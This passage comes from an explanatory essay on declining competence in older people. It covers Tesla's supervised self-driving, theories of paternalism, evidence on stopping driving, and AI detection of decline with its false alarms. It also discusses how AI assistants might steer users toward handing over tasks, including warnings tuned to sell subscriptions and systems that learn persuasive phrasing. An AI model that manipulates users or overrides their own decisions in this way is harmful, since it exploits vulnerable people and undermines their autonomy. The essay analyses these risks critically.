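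NHTSA objected in a letter to Tesla that the messages encouraged people to use FSD when they might be unable to supervise it. The agency asked Tesla to explain how the messages fitted with its manuals and to reply by 30 September.

The camera does not always prevent a serious crash. Landymore reports that in October 2026 a Tesla running FSD hit a police car at the scene of an earlier crash, after its driver allegedly fell asleep. Two officers went to hospital with serious injuries.

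Tesla is seeking approval to sell FSD in Europe and has asked for several exemptions from the rules there. One of these, described in Tesla's *Article 39*, would let the car start a manoeuvre such as a lane change even when its monitoring has found the driver inattentive. Tesla argues that this is rare, since a warning about the driver's attention came in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes on FSD in North America. That is still about 13 million lane changes, and the 2.5% is an average across drivers of all ages.

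### Is the owner safer with FSD?

Tesla's best evidence compares its own cars with each other. *Article 39* reports that cars on FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The reduction was largest on main roads through towns and smallest on local streets, where many older people do much of their driving. Tesla also reports 67% fewer signs of driver fatigue on highways. If those signs include drifting within the lane, any system that steers would produce part of that reduction, whether or not the driver is awake.

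Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or how complicated the road is. People may switch FSD on for the easy miles and take over for the hard ones, which would make the system look safer than it is. Tesla describes the results as associations, not proof that FSD caused the difference, but elsewhere it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

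Tesla's leaders have called FSD ten times as safe as a human driver. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object to how Tesla supports such claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla compared its own airbag-deployment crashes with a federal count of crashes that required towing, which includes many milder ones. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, safety researcher Koopman calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery".

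The comparison between Teslas is the stronger evidence because neither of the senators' objections affects it. But a third objection does, because Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers the car into danger and the driver takes over ten seconds before the crash, Tesla counts it as a crash in manual driving.

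Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not how many miles their cars drive. The senators say that Tesla is the only company that routinely has the details of its crashes blacked out as confidential. Hill and Parkinson (2026) met the same obstacle when they looked into deaths in federal records for *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. NHTSA's July request for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024 may help.

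Even with perfect figures of this kind, we could not answer the question for an impaired driver. Tesla's collision rates describe the car together with its supervisor, so they already reflect the benefit of alert drivers correcting the car's mistakes. In the invented figures below, the unsupervised car would crash 50 times over some long distance, and the supervisor prevents a share of those crashes.

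| Driver | Crashes when driving alone | Share of the car's crashes the driver prevents | Crashes with the car supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical owner | 20 | 80% | 10 |
| Older owner whose driving has become dangerous | 60 | 40% | 30 |
| Older owner who drives nearly as well as ever but is slow to take over | 25 | 40% | 30 |

The typical owner halves their risk with FSD, much as in Tesla's data, and so does the owner whose driving has become dangerous. She would be right to say that the car drives more safely than she does, but she would still crash three times as often as the typical owner with the same car. The third owner is worse off with FSD and would probably never suspect it, because the advertised average shows a lower risk.

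The second owner's purchase makes other people safer if she would otherwise have kept driving, because FSD halves the danger she poses to them. If the crash would otherwise have persuaded her to switch to taxis, the purchase makes them less safe, because she keeps driving and has 30 crashes for every 20 a typical driver has.

Giving up driving would have been a loss for the 93-year-old, who can now visit her son, and crash rates don't measure that benefit. The loss is greater in the many parts of the United States that have no bus service. But Birsen Donmez, an engineering professor at the University of Toronto, told *Fast Company* that such owners don't know the limits of these systems, according to Landymore.

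An owner could learn more about how well she supervises the car by having a driving instructor sit beside her while it drives and seeing how often the instructor reacts before she does. An ordinary road test wouldn't show this because it measures how well she drives.

### Robotaxis remove the supervisor

A robotaxi does all the driving, so the passenger's eyesight and reactions don't affect the risk. She still has to be able to order the ride and get into the car. The company, not the passenger, is responsible for preventing mistakes on the trip. Waymo, which runs such a service, has remote staff who help cars that get stuck.

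Tesla now offers this too. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA is checking how Tesla certified that they meet federal safety standards. It is also weighing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Nobody has reported a crash in connection with the allegation.

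Where robotaxis are available, they suit someone who can no longer supervise better than a car that needs supervision. But few places have them, and a city service won't take a 93-year-old to her son 400 miles away. Switching to robotaxis also means giving up her car, which the supervised version lets her keep.

Some buyers may get a car that needs supervision now and hope that new software will remove that need before their own attention fails. That plan is risky. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) reports Tesla's admission that the hardware in millions of its older cars can't support full self-driving. A car lasts about 13 years on average, and an 89-year-old may lose the ability to supervise it much sooner.

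## When is stepping in paternalistic?

The son of the 89-year-old Tesla owner suggested a new car, and she was free to refuse. If he had sold her old car without asking, to keep her from hurting herself, that would have been paternalistic. He might still have been right, depending on whom her driving endangered and how well she understood the danger.

### Mill, Dworkin and Feinberg

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, an idea now known as the harm principle. When a choice affects only the person who makes it, others may advise, persuade or avoid that person. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

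Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments behind this rule. The first, which evidence could overturn, is that people know their own feelings and circumstances best, so outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. The second is that running one's own life is part of being a person, which makes choosing "a good that is independent of the wisdom of what is chosen", so evidence that people choose badly does not refute it.

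Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets three conditions for an act to be paternalistic. The act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, they have not consented to it, and the person interfering does so only because they believe it will promote the other's welfare, interests or values. A daughter who changes the password on her father's brokerage account to stop him losing money meets all three. Withholding information can also count as interference, so software that hid risky funds from him might be paternalistic too.

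The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished hard from soft paternalism. As *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) summarizes the distinction, hard paternalism overrides a voluntary choice that affects only the chooser, while soft paternalism interferes with a choice that is substantially nonvoluntary, for example because the person doesn't know what they are doing. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. A soft paternalist may stop someone long enough to inform them, but must then respect their decision.

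Mill's example is a person about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person does not want to fall into the river.

### A free choice based on a false belief

Someone who hasn't noticed their own decline is like the person at the bridge. Nobody is forcing them, but they are wrong about a fact that matters to their choice.

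Comparing decline to Mill's unsafe bridge supports less interference than it first seems to. Mill allowed force only where the bridge was certain to be unsafe, and thought that people facing only a risk of harm should be warned and then left to decide for themselves. Decline usually brings a risk of harm, not a certainty. Even among drivers over 80 who had failed a road test, very few had an injury crash in the next two years. There is also usually time to talk, since people rarely lose their savings within a few hours.

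A person warned about Mill's unsafe bridge can look at the planks, but someone with anosognosia may be unable to see their own impairment, so a warning may not work. Mill's exception for people who cannot reflect properly would plausibly cover them. The exception is harder to apply to a surgeon who disputes a bad test result, because he may be unable to see his impairment, unwilling to admit it, or correct that the test is wrong. If his colleagues treated his disbelief as a symptom, he would have no way to challenge a mistake.

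False beliefs about oneself are also very common. All 125 older drivers whom Marottoli and Richardson interviewed thought they drove at least as well as the average person their age. If every such error made a choice nonvoluntary, soft paternalists could overrule almost anybody. The error should matter only if the person would choose differently without it.

The delegation rule separates facts from values. An outsider may know the error rates and the loss per error better than the person doing the task, but how much that person values doing it is up to them. Suppose two people each make one financial decision a year, with 10,000 at stake, and an AI would err 1% of the time. Both believe their own error rate is 1.5%, but it is really 3%. They think delegating would save them 50 a year, but it would save 200. One puts the cost of handing over and the value of control together at 100 and the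 other at 300, so neither delegates. If they learned their real error rate, the first would delegate and the second would not.

Stepping in corrects a factual mistake for the first person but overrides the second person's values, even though the two behave identically. Mill's claim that people know themselves best holds up poorly for how skilled they are, as the studies of drivers and doctors show, but much better for how much they value a skill. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Dworkin quotes, doubted even that. He thought Mill had in mind a middle-aged man with settled desires whom others could not easily influence.

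### Protecting the person or protecting others

Mill's harm principle allows us to stop a dangerous driver or surgeon without relying on a theory of paternalism. He added that harm to others can justify interference but does not always do so. A hospital still has to show that a restriction would protect patients and that a lighter one would not be enough.

Taking over someone's own savings for their benefit is paternalistic. Stepping in when a husband is trading away money that his wife also depends on is only partly paternalistic, since Mill thought the law could force people to meet their duties to their families. Adult children who hope for an inheritance have a weaker claim, because Mill accepted that people often legitimately deprive others of something those others had reasonably hoped to get.

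Almost any private risk can be made to look like a harm to others. Dworkin describes a Rhode Island court that upheld a law requiring motorcycle helmets partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense. He found this reasoning very dubious. By the same logic, the state could justify taking over the accounts of any pensioner who might one day need benefits.

Restrictions on older drivers can protect other road users but shift some of the danger to older pedestrians and cyclists. The University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety* describes a rule Japan introduced in 2017. Drivers aged 75 and over who do badly on a cognitive test must have a doctor rule out dementia before they can renew their licence. Researchers compared police records from before and after the change. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that by the end of 2019 there had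 been about 3,670 fewer collisions than expected, but 959 more injuries among older pedestrians and cyclists.

Those totals don't cancel out, because a collision may hurt nobody or several people. Men accounted for 88% of the fall in collisions, while women accounted for 83% of the extra injuries, according to Streetsblog USA's *Cognitive Screenings for Aging Drivers Cut Some Crashes* (2023). Some of these women may have walked or cycled because their husbands had stopped driving, though that is a guess. The researchers recommend using screening to remove only the drivers most likely to crash soon.

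### What happens to people who stop driving

People who stop driving tend to do worse afterwards. Chihuri, Mielenz and colleagues (2015) reviewed 16 studies in *Driving Cessation and Health Outcomes in Older Adults*. They combined the five that followed people over time and measured depression, and found that people who had stopped driving had 1.91 times the odds of increased depressive symptoms compared with people who still drove. If 15% of drivers developed such symptoms, about 25% of former drivers would.

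In one study in the review, people who had stopped driving were nearly five times as likely to enter long-term care. In another, they were four to six times as likely to die within three years. In a study of healthier people, those who had stopped had a 68% higher risk of death over five years. A fourth study linked stopping to a 51% reduction in people's networks of friends and relatives over 13 years.

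Illness could explain much of this link, because it makes people stop driving. People with depression are more likely to stop, for example, and people who stop in their last year of life raise the death rate of former drivers even if stopping did them no harm. Researchers can't randomly assign people to stop driving, so they try to adjust for people's health before they stopped.

*The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults* (Hirai, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2020) followed 2,704 drivers and 140 former drivers for about six years and counted how many died or became eligible for publicly insured long-term care.

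| Group | Cases per 1,000 people per year | Risk compared with drivers | Same, adjusted for earlier health and habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still driving | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped, used public transport or a bicycle | 82 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Stopped, only driven by others | 119 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The adjustment removed much of the extra risk, and health problems the questionnaire missed could explain more of it. The results also suggest that getting about independently protects people, but those who can still cycle are probably fitter to begin with. A direct test found no clear sign that public transport or cycling reduced the effect of stopping.

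A Danish study, *What are the impacts of giving up the driving licence?* (Siren and Haustein, 2014), found less harm from giving up driving. Siren and Haustein interviewed people shortly before or after their licences expired at 70, and again about two years later. Of 771 licence holders, 80 did not renew. These 80 were already in worse health at the first interview, so the researchers concluded that poor health was more likely a cause of stopping than an effect. Those who gave up their licences still went out about as often as before. They had more unmet wishes to go out than people who renewed, especially for leisure, but part of that gap existed at the start. Most of the 80 had planned to give up, so the study offers little evidence about people who are made to stop.

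The evidence of social harm is stronger. *Neighbourhood transportation, elapsed years, and well-being after surrendering the driver's licence* (2022) compared changes over three years among 4,894 older Japanese people and found that those who had recently given up their licences met friends less often, whether or not they had good public transport nearby. The link was weaker among those who had given up their licences more than three years earlier, perhaps because people adapt. The study's estimate for general health was too imprecise to interpret.

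Stopping driving therefore probably leaves many people with less company and may lower their mood. The figures for care homes and deaths are poor evidence of how taking away someone's keys would affect them.

### Losing control

How people stop driving may matter as much as losing the car. The US National Academies cite evidence that people who give up their licences voluntarily are less likely to become depressed or lose confidence than those whose licences are revoked. But people whose licences are revoked may also be sicker, and the National Academies stress how little is known. *The mental health outcomes of driving cessation for older people* (Liddle, Scott and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 studies, lists a sense of control among the factors that influence how people cope, along with social life, transport and time.

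Depending on others need not feel like losing control. Someone who asks a neighbour for a lift, for example, still decides where to go. In the Danish study, people's sense of being in charge of their lives was only weakly related to how much they depended on others for transport (a correlation of about 0.1). That sense of control fell by similar amounts among those who renewed their licences and those who didn't.

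All of this concerns cars. Losing control of money could hurt less than losing a car, because other people don't see it happen, or more, because someone who has to ask for money also has to explain their other choices.

### Stopping while still safe

Some people give up driving too early without anyone forcing them. *Driving cessation and health* surveyed all 1,476 Finnish women born in 1927 who gave up their licences at 70, and a similar number who renewed. Those who gave up were in poorer health, but mostly had conditions that reduce well-being and mobility without impairing driving, so many seem to have been fit to drive.

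*Why Do Older Women Limit Their Driving More Than Older Men?* (Barrett, Mimbs and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,726 Floridians aged 50 and over and found that women restricted their driving more than men partly because they rated their own ability lower. Those lower ratings may have been partly accurate. The RAC Foundation's *Gender Differences in the Behaviour of Older Drivers* (2018) reports that British women over 70 crash more per mile than men of that age. It also reports that women's average mileage falls from about 5,200 miles a year at 50 to 2,000 at 70. Some women may therefore have lost skill because they doubted it and drove less.

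AA New Zealand suggests that officials may have made older drivers there more anxious by the way they presented well-meant messages about self-regulation. Training can also sometimes make stopping unnecessary. In the RAC Foundation's report, almost half of the drivers whom assessors had classed as "unsafe – review" passed as safe after a course of lessons, so a relative who had made one of these drivers stop after the first assessment would have done so unnecessarily.

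### Other ways stepping in goes wrong

Age is a poor reason to restrict anyone, but it can reasonably decide whom to test first, since testing everyone produces many false alarms. Older Japanese drivers cause fewer collisions per kilometre than younger ones, although their rate rises with age, as Hirai and colleagues point out. Yet *News Coverage of Older Drivers’ Fatal Car Crashes* cites a 2019 police survey in which 80% of 2,000 people wanted further changes to licensing for older drivers. Participants in *Behind the wheel*, a consultation with older drivers, asked for tests of competence at every age. The lawsuit over Yale's screening of doctors concerns a similar question about age.

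Relatives may also take one failing as proof of general incapacity. The 78-year-old cancer surgeon lost the right to operate but kept seeing patients, which fit his assessment better than stopping work altogether would have. Someone who gets lost while driving may still know exactly who she wants to leave her house to, so mental capacity law in England treats each decision separately.

An AI could continuously monitor someone's spending, typing or driving for signs of decline, but frequent checks produce false alarms. If a monthly check wrongly flags a healthy person 1% of the time, and each check is independent, that person has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Constant monitoring also reduces the privacy of people who never decline. People who fear the consequences of being flagged may hide their mistakes, as some pilots hide illnesses from their medical examiners.

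Older people can also lose the right to take risks that younger people are free to take. A 40-year-old may put all her savings into one company without passing a memory test. If her 80-year-old mother understands the odds and does the same, the two cases differ only in how much the family worries.

Taking over a task because someone seems unable to do it can also make them unable to do it. One defence of paternalism is that a short restriction can preserve a person's long-term autonomy, as when someone keeps a friend from taking a drug that destroys the mind. But a son who pays all of his father's bills may reduce his father's long-term autonomy. After two years without practice, the father may really be unable to manage the bills, and the son will feel that he was right to take over.

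### Would they choose differently if they knew?

Defenders of stepping in reply that leaving people alone is not neutral, because someone who misjudges their own skill is stuck with a choice they would reject if they knew the facts. They argue that intervening gives such people what they really want.

If that is true, telling them the facts should often be enough. In the experiment with American investors, showing unaware people their own memory score raised the share who said they would turn to an adviser from 51% to 69%. The score seems to have changed about 18 minds in 100, while 31 in 100 still wouldn't have sought an adviser. The reply fits the 18, who didn't need anyone to overrule them, but not the 31, unless they misunderstood the score. Similarly, The Conversation's *Driving in old age* reports a UK survey in which only 9% of drivers had ever considered giving up driving, but most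 said they would if they had a health condition and a professional advised them to stop.

The reply is stronger for people who can no longer take in the facts, because they are not really making the decision that leaving them alone would respect. But somebody then has to work out what they would have wanted. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judging people by standards within their own outlook, including those of their "true" or "ideal" self, from judging them by wholly external standards. A son can easily mistake his own caution for what his mother's ideal self would want.

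What the mother said earlier is better evidence. Most of the Vanguard clients wanted to keep control of their money until almost the last moment, but most also worried about holding on too long. A son would go against that wish if he took over at the first missed bill, and would ignore that worry if he did nothing when his mother could no longer follow a bank statement. Even clear instructions can go out of date. Mill, whom Dworkin quotes, trusted people's judgement least when they made irrevocable decisions about what would be good for them in a distant future they had not yet experienced.

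## Should an AI suggest handing over, or discourage it?

An AI agent that pays a man's bills may have a better record of his mistakes than his son does. If that record shows that he has started paying invoices twice, the agent's designers have to decide whether it should tell him, suggest that he hand over the job, or encourage him to keep doing it himself.

### The case for suggesting it

People often miss their own decline, and the people around them are slow to mention it. Michigan Medicine's *Majority of older adults with cognitive impairment still drive* describes a study of more than 600 Texans over 65 whose test scores suggested impairment. About 61% still drove, and around a third of all caregivers had concerns about the driving. Lewis Morgenstern, the senior researcher, thinks driving is probably appropriate for some people with mild impairment but not for others. Personal feedback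 reaches at least some people who are unaware of a problem, such as the investors who were more willing to consult an adviser after seeing their own memory scores.

An assistant can gather evidence that nobody else has. Suppose a woman pays 20 bills a month and her error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, so she makes about ten mistakes a year instead of five. She will struggle to notice, because the mistakes come weeks apart. Software that counts them would give fairly clear evidence of the change, since at her old rate she would make ten or more in only about one year in 40. The count also measures how well she does the very task she might delegate. But the software would have to recognise which payments were mistakes, and the count could also rise because she moved house that year and had more complicated bills.

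### Detecting decline from driving and conversation

Most research tries to detect illness from behaviour instead of counting errors at a task. The best evidence comes from the American project that logged older drivers' trips for up to 40 months and found that those with mild cognitive impairment came to drive less often and less far. Chen, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Early Detours*, tested how well the logs alone could separate 56 drivers with the condition from 265 without it. Given one random driver from each group, the method rates the impaired driver as the more likely case 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. News reports often mistake this figure, called the AUC, for the share of people classified correctly.

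The AUC rose to 0.87 in the published version of the study when the researchers added demographic details, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease and cognitive test scores, according to Practical Neurology's *Driving Patterns May Reveal Early Cognitive Decline*. Without the driving data, those factors reached 0.76, as Meenan reports in *Are Driving Habits Linked to Brain Health?* The driving logs therefore added information that a clinic's usual data did not contain. Most of the participants were white and highly educated, so the method may be less accurate for other people.

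The two groups drove much alike at first, and differences appeared only over time. A detector would therefore need a long record of each driver, which someone who has just bought the car doesn't have. The impaired drivers also had fewer speeding events as time went on. We would expect people who are sensibly compensating to take shorter trips and drive more slowly, so the software may flag some drivers for being careful. A hip operation or a new grandchild nearby could also change someone's trips.

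An earlier result looks better. *LiveDrive AI* cites an analysis of LongROAD, the American study of older drivers, that combined driving data with demographic details and scored 0.88 on F1, a measure that is high only if a method catches most cases and most of its warnings are right. But *Sensor-Detected Differences in Behaviors of Older Drivers* reports that only 64 of the 2,977 drivers had evidence of mild cognitive impairment or dementia, and that age was the strongest predictor. With so few cases to learn from, a method can pick up quirks of those people, so it needs testing on new drivers. Some studies are far smaller. *Leveraging Naturalistic Driving Digital Biomarkers for Early Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection* had 22 participants, three of whom withdrew.

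Detecting impairment is also different from detecting unsafe driving. *Sensor-Detected Differences in Behaviors of Older Drivers* cites an Australian study, based on road tests, cognitive tests and surveys, in which drivers with mild cognitive impairment had some extra difficulty with junctions, parking and finding their way. The researchers did not think these difficulties justified restricting the drivers.

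Conversation is a weaker source of evidence so far. Gautam, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults*, had a chatbot interview 153 Americans aged 55 and over by text about their work, family and daily life. They then asked several AI models to identify from the answers which people thought they were in cognitive decline. The best result was 23 right out of 31 people (74%), compared with 20 right if the answer had been "no decline" for everyone. The researchers tried 18 combinations of model and method on the same 31 people, with results from 48% to 74%, so the best result was probably partly luck.

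The bigger problem is that the models predicted whether participants believed they were experiencing cognitive decline, based on a yes-or-no question they had answered before the interview. A perfect model would therefore identify people who already know or suspect that something is wrong, miss everyone who is declining without noticing, and flag healthy people who worry. The interviews were almost useless for predicting scores on the study's one objective measure, a timed letter-comparison task.

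More capable models would not fix this, because they would still be learning to predict people's opinions of themselves. Earlier studies had some success identifying people with dementia or mild impairment from their speech, especially when they described a picture or recalled their own lives. Gautam and colleagues suggest adding speech and timing to the text. The time someone takes to type a reply might reveal slowing that their words do not, but the study did not test that.

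### Two wrong warnings for every right one

Even a good detector of declining competence produces mostly false alarms when few people have declined, as would a test given to doctors in their forties. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 users have a material decline, and a detector catches 90% of them and correctly clears 90% of the rest. It flags 45 of the 50, but also 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of its 140 warnings (32%) are correct.

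| Illustrative case, per 1,000 users | Users in decline | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector above | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Same detector, decline as rare as in LongROAD | 21 | 19 | 98 | 17% |
| Detector as good as the driving logs (AUC 0.82) | 50 | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| First detector, used only where relatives are already worried | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |

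The third row assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and sets the detector to clear 90% of healthy users. At that setting, it catches only half of the people in decline, so today's driving logs fall well short of the detector in the example. The last row assumes that a fifth of users whose relatives are worried have declined. LongROAD probably missed some cases because it relied on yearly interviews and medical records.

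A second test helps a great deal. If all 140 people flagged in the first row took a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes were independent of the first's, about 50 would fail it, and roughly 40 of those would be in decline. That would raise the share of correct warnings to about 81%. Real tests rarely make independent mistakes. For example, a man with arthritis may do badly on two different typing tests for the same reason.

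By these numbers, a message such as "Your memory may be failing, so let us manage your money" would be wrong about the decline two times in three. Healthy people who believed it might give up a task they do well and then lose the skill through lack of practice. The assistant could instead show the user what happened, for example that two bills were paid twice this month, and ask whether they want to look at them. That message is accurate whatever the cause, and the user can check it.

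The assistant could also tell users that most people who get the warning have no serious problem. This is honest, but it gives people who are declining a reason to ignore the warning, and these people are the most likely to think they are fine. A list of duplicate payments is harder to explain away than a probability. A detector based on driving patterns can't produce a list of errors, because a shorter trip isn't a mistake, so it can justify at most a suggestion to take a proper driving assessment.

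### When the company selling the remedy makes the diagnosis

A company that tells people their skills are slipping may also sell the replacement, as when Tesla's cars suggested its self-driving feature to drowsy drivers, so it can profit from false alarms. If the detector flags 140 of every 1,000 users and 30% of those flagged buy a subscription, about 28 of the 42 buyers will have had no decline.

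The company could sell more by making the detector more sensitive. If it flagged 20% of healthy users instead of 10%, it would catch about 48 of the 50 people in decline instead of 45. Warnings would rise from 140 to 238 and sales from 42 to 71, but only 3 of the 98 extra warnings would go to people in decline. A team that tests different settings and keeps whichever sells best will end up there without intending to deceive anyone, and every version of the warning will be right some of the time.

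Companies can also have a financial reason not to warn customers that their competence has fallen. A company that earns a commission on purchases may lose money if it tells a customer that their judgement is slipping. A carmaker that sells a driving system needing an alert supervisor has little reason to tell owners that they can no longer supervise it. Customers should therefore be as wary when a company gives no warning as when it gives one.

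Having someone other than the AI's seller test the user's competence would remove much of the problem. The assistant could refer a worried user to a doctor, a driving instructor or an independent test, and the company could publish how often the assistant's warnings are right. A user can't judge a warning from the conversation alone, especially if the system has learned which phrases persuade people. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which studies manipulative design in AI conversations, notes that nobody appears to have tested whether making people pause and think protects them from such manipulation.

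### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers only systems that materially distort the person's behaviour, whether or not the company intended that, and that cause significant harm to someone or are reasonably likely to. It took effect in February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

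The ban would plausibly cover an agent that picks out users with failing memories and pressures them into moving their savings into a costly fund. It is much less likely to cover the sale of a needless $20 subscription, though the Act's preamble says that harm can build up over time. An accurate warning followed by an offer of help would normally be lawful. The preamble also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

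Many of these people fall outside the listed groups. A 45-year-old accountant who has lost skill by relying on AI is not vulnerable because of age or disability, and neither is someone who is merely tired. A separate ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques covers everyone, but it also requires significant harm. Neither ban requires a company to tell users about a decline it has detected or limits how many false alarms it may send. Enforcement would also be difficult because a regulator would have to show that the prompt distorted a choice the person might well have made anyway.

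### The case for discouraging it

An AI could instead nudge people to keep doing the task themselves. That would preserve the skill they need to check the AI and give them a recent record of how well they work alone. They could also cope if the service failed or became too expensive.

Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, propose sorting tasks by what the person already knows. If they can do a task and check the result, they may hand it to the AI and monitor it. If they know part of it, the AI can help them learn the rest. If they can't do it at all, the AI will replace them. A fourth group of tasks, such as mentoring and ethical review, should stay with people. Tsim and Gutoreva designed the scheme for learners and did not test it. The scheme relies on people's own view of what they know, so someone in decline may keep a task in the first group after losing the ability to check the result.

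Designers have tried to keep people thinking with "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt someone before they accept an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists in aviation and to "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine, in which doctors stop to consider whether they have missed something. Software can do the same by making people commit to their own answer first, or by asking them why the AI might be wrong.

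Forcing functions often work better than having the AI explain itself. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. But forcing functions can also fail. When 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they worked least well for participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

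In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, an October study at Microsoft Research, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested a friendlier version. They had 297 American workers write two business briefs with AI. For the first brief, a randomly chosen half had to answer questions, such as who the reader was and what the brief should achieve and cover, before the AI would draft anything. Nobody got the questions for the second brief.

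| | With the questions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load, first brief (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Recalled topic of first brief three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Time on second brief (no questions for anyone) | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Recalled topic of second brief | 54% | 38% |

The workers who had answered the questions wrote slightly better briefs. On a four-point scale, an AI scored their first briefs about 0.09 points higher and their second briefs 0.07 points higher. Human raters, who read a fifth of the briefs, saw a larger gain of about 0.4 points on each. But the workers who had answered the questions also rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. The recall figures are less reliable because only 159 people returned for that test.

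The study is good evidence that a little friction can improve how people direct an AI. It doesn't show whether friction preserves the ability to work without one, because both groups used AI for both briefs. On the second brief, 37% of the workers who had answered the questions and 44% of the others pasted the task's wording into the AI, even though the best work could earn a bonus.

Kewenig and colleagues cite two experiments that did test people unaided, with differing results. In one, students who had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI did no better at the time but gained most on a later task without it. In the other, people who practised writing cover letters with an AI that showed them good examples put in less effort than others, yet wrote better letters on their own afterwards. So building skill doesn't always take more effort. Both experiments were about learning, so their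 results may not apply to a 75-year-old trying to keep a skill learned 50 years ago.

Companies also have a reason to leave out questions that make users think. If those questions lower users' ratings of the AI's helpfulness, a company that designs for satisfaction will remove them, even though they improve the work.

### Friction burdens the people who need help most

A healthy person of 34, the average age in Kewenig's study, can spare 11 minutes and some extra effort, but someone whose memory is failing may give up on the tool. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI health apps, chatbots and memory training. They interviewed 31 directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14.

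Some people liked being made to think. One man who had lost his medicine said the app asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually worked out where it was. But almost everyone with mild impairment also found the safeguards burdensome in some way. A 60-year-old said an app kept asking him questions when he was already tired, until he no longer wanted to use it. He also couldn't change the time of his own reminder without a second person's face scan. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," said another man, whose app told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself.

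Caregivers said that people with severe impairment seldom objected. Meng and colleagues warn against reading this as success. These people may have adapted or lost the ability to complain, or a caregiver may have been working through the steps for them, so that the burden had shifted to the caregiver. One man with moderate impairment said that limited information now suited him, although it would once have made him angry.

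This objection is strong against friction that an app applies to everyone, or to everyone with a diagnosis. Adjusting the friction to each person might answer it, but the app would then have to know how impaired each person is, which brings back the false-alarm problem. If the app wrongly classed a healthy woman as impaired, she would need her daughter's permission to change an alarm.

An agent can protect people in decline without identifying them by adding friction only when the stakes are high. It could ask every user, of any age, to wait a day before sending a large payment to a new recipient, but let everyone reorder washing powder without delay. This does little to keep their skills in practice, though, because they would be confirming payments rather than working out what to pay.

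### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, describes acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude should supply it unless the person has said they want to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude is against their interests. Claude should consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If it disagrees with a decision about the user's own affairs, it may say so but should respect the choice.

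OpenAI puts more weight on leaving the decision with the user. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) says that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" without steering them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that the company aims to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. That aim addresses the conflict of interest, because it rules out warnings tuned to sell subscriptions.

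Suppose an 80-year-old who has always enjoyed managing her investments begins to make arithmetic mistakes in her messages, and asks the assistant only to check her sums. Under Anthropic's test, the assistant could correct the sums and mention the pattern, since she would probably want to know. Under OpenAI's principle, it could tell her about the mistakes, because she can't make her best decision without the facts, but urging her to hand over her investments would come closer to steering her. The two companies' models might respond in much the same way.

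Neither approach works well for a user who can't understand the facts. Under Anthropic's test, the assistant considers what she would endorse on reflection, but she may be losing the ability to reflect. The assistant would have to guess what she would have wanted, as a relative does, but probably with less knowledge of her life. OpenAI's approach would leave her in charge of a decision she no longer understands. Soft paternalists would accept some interference at that point, but an assistant that infers incapacity from a few wrong sums will often be mistaken.

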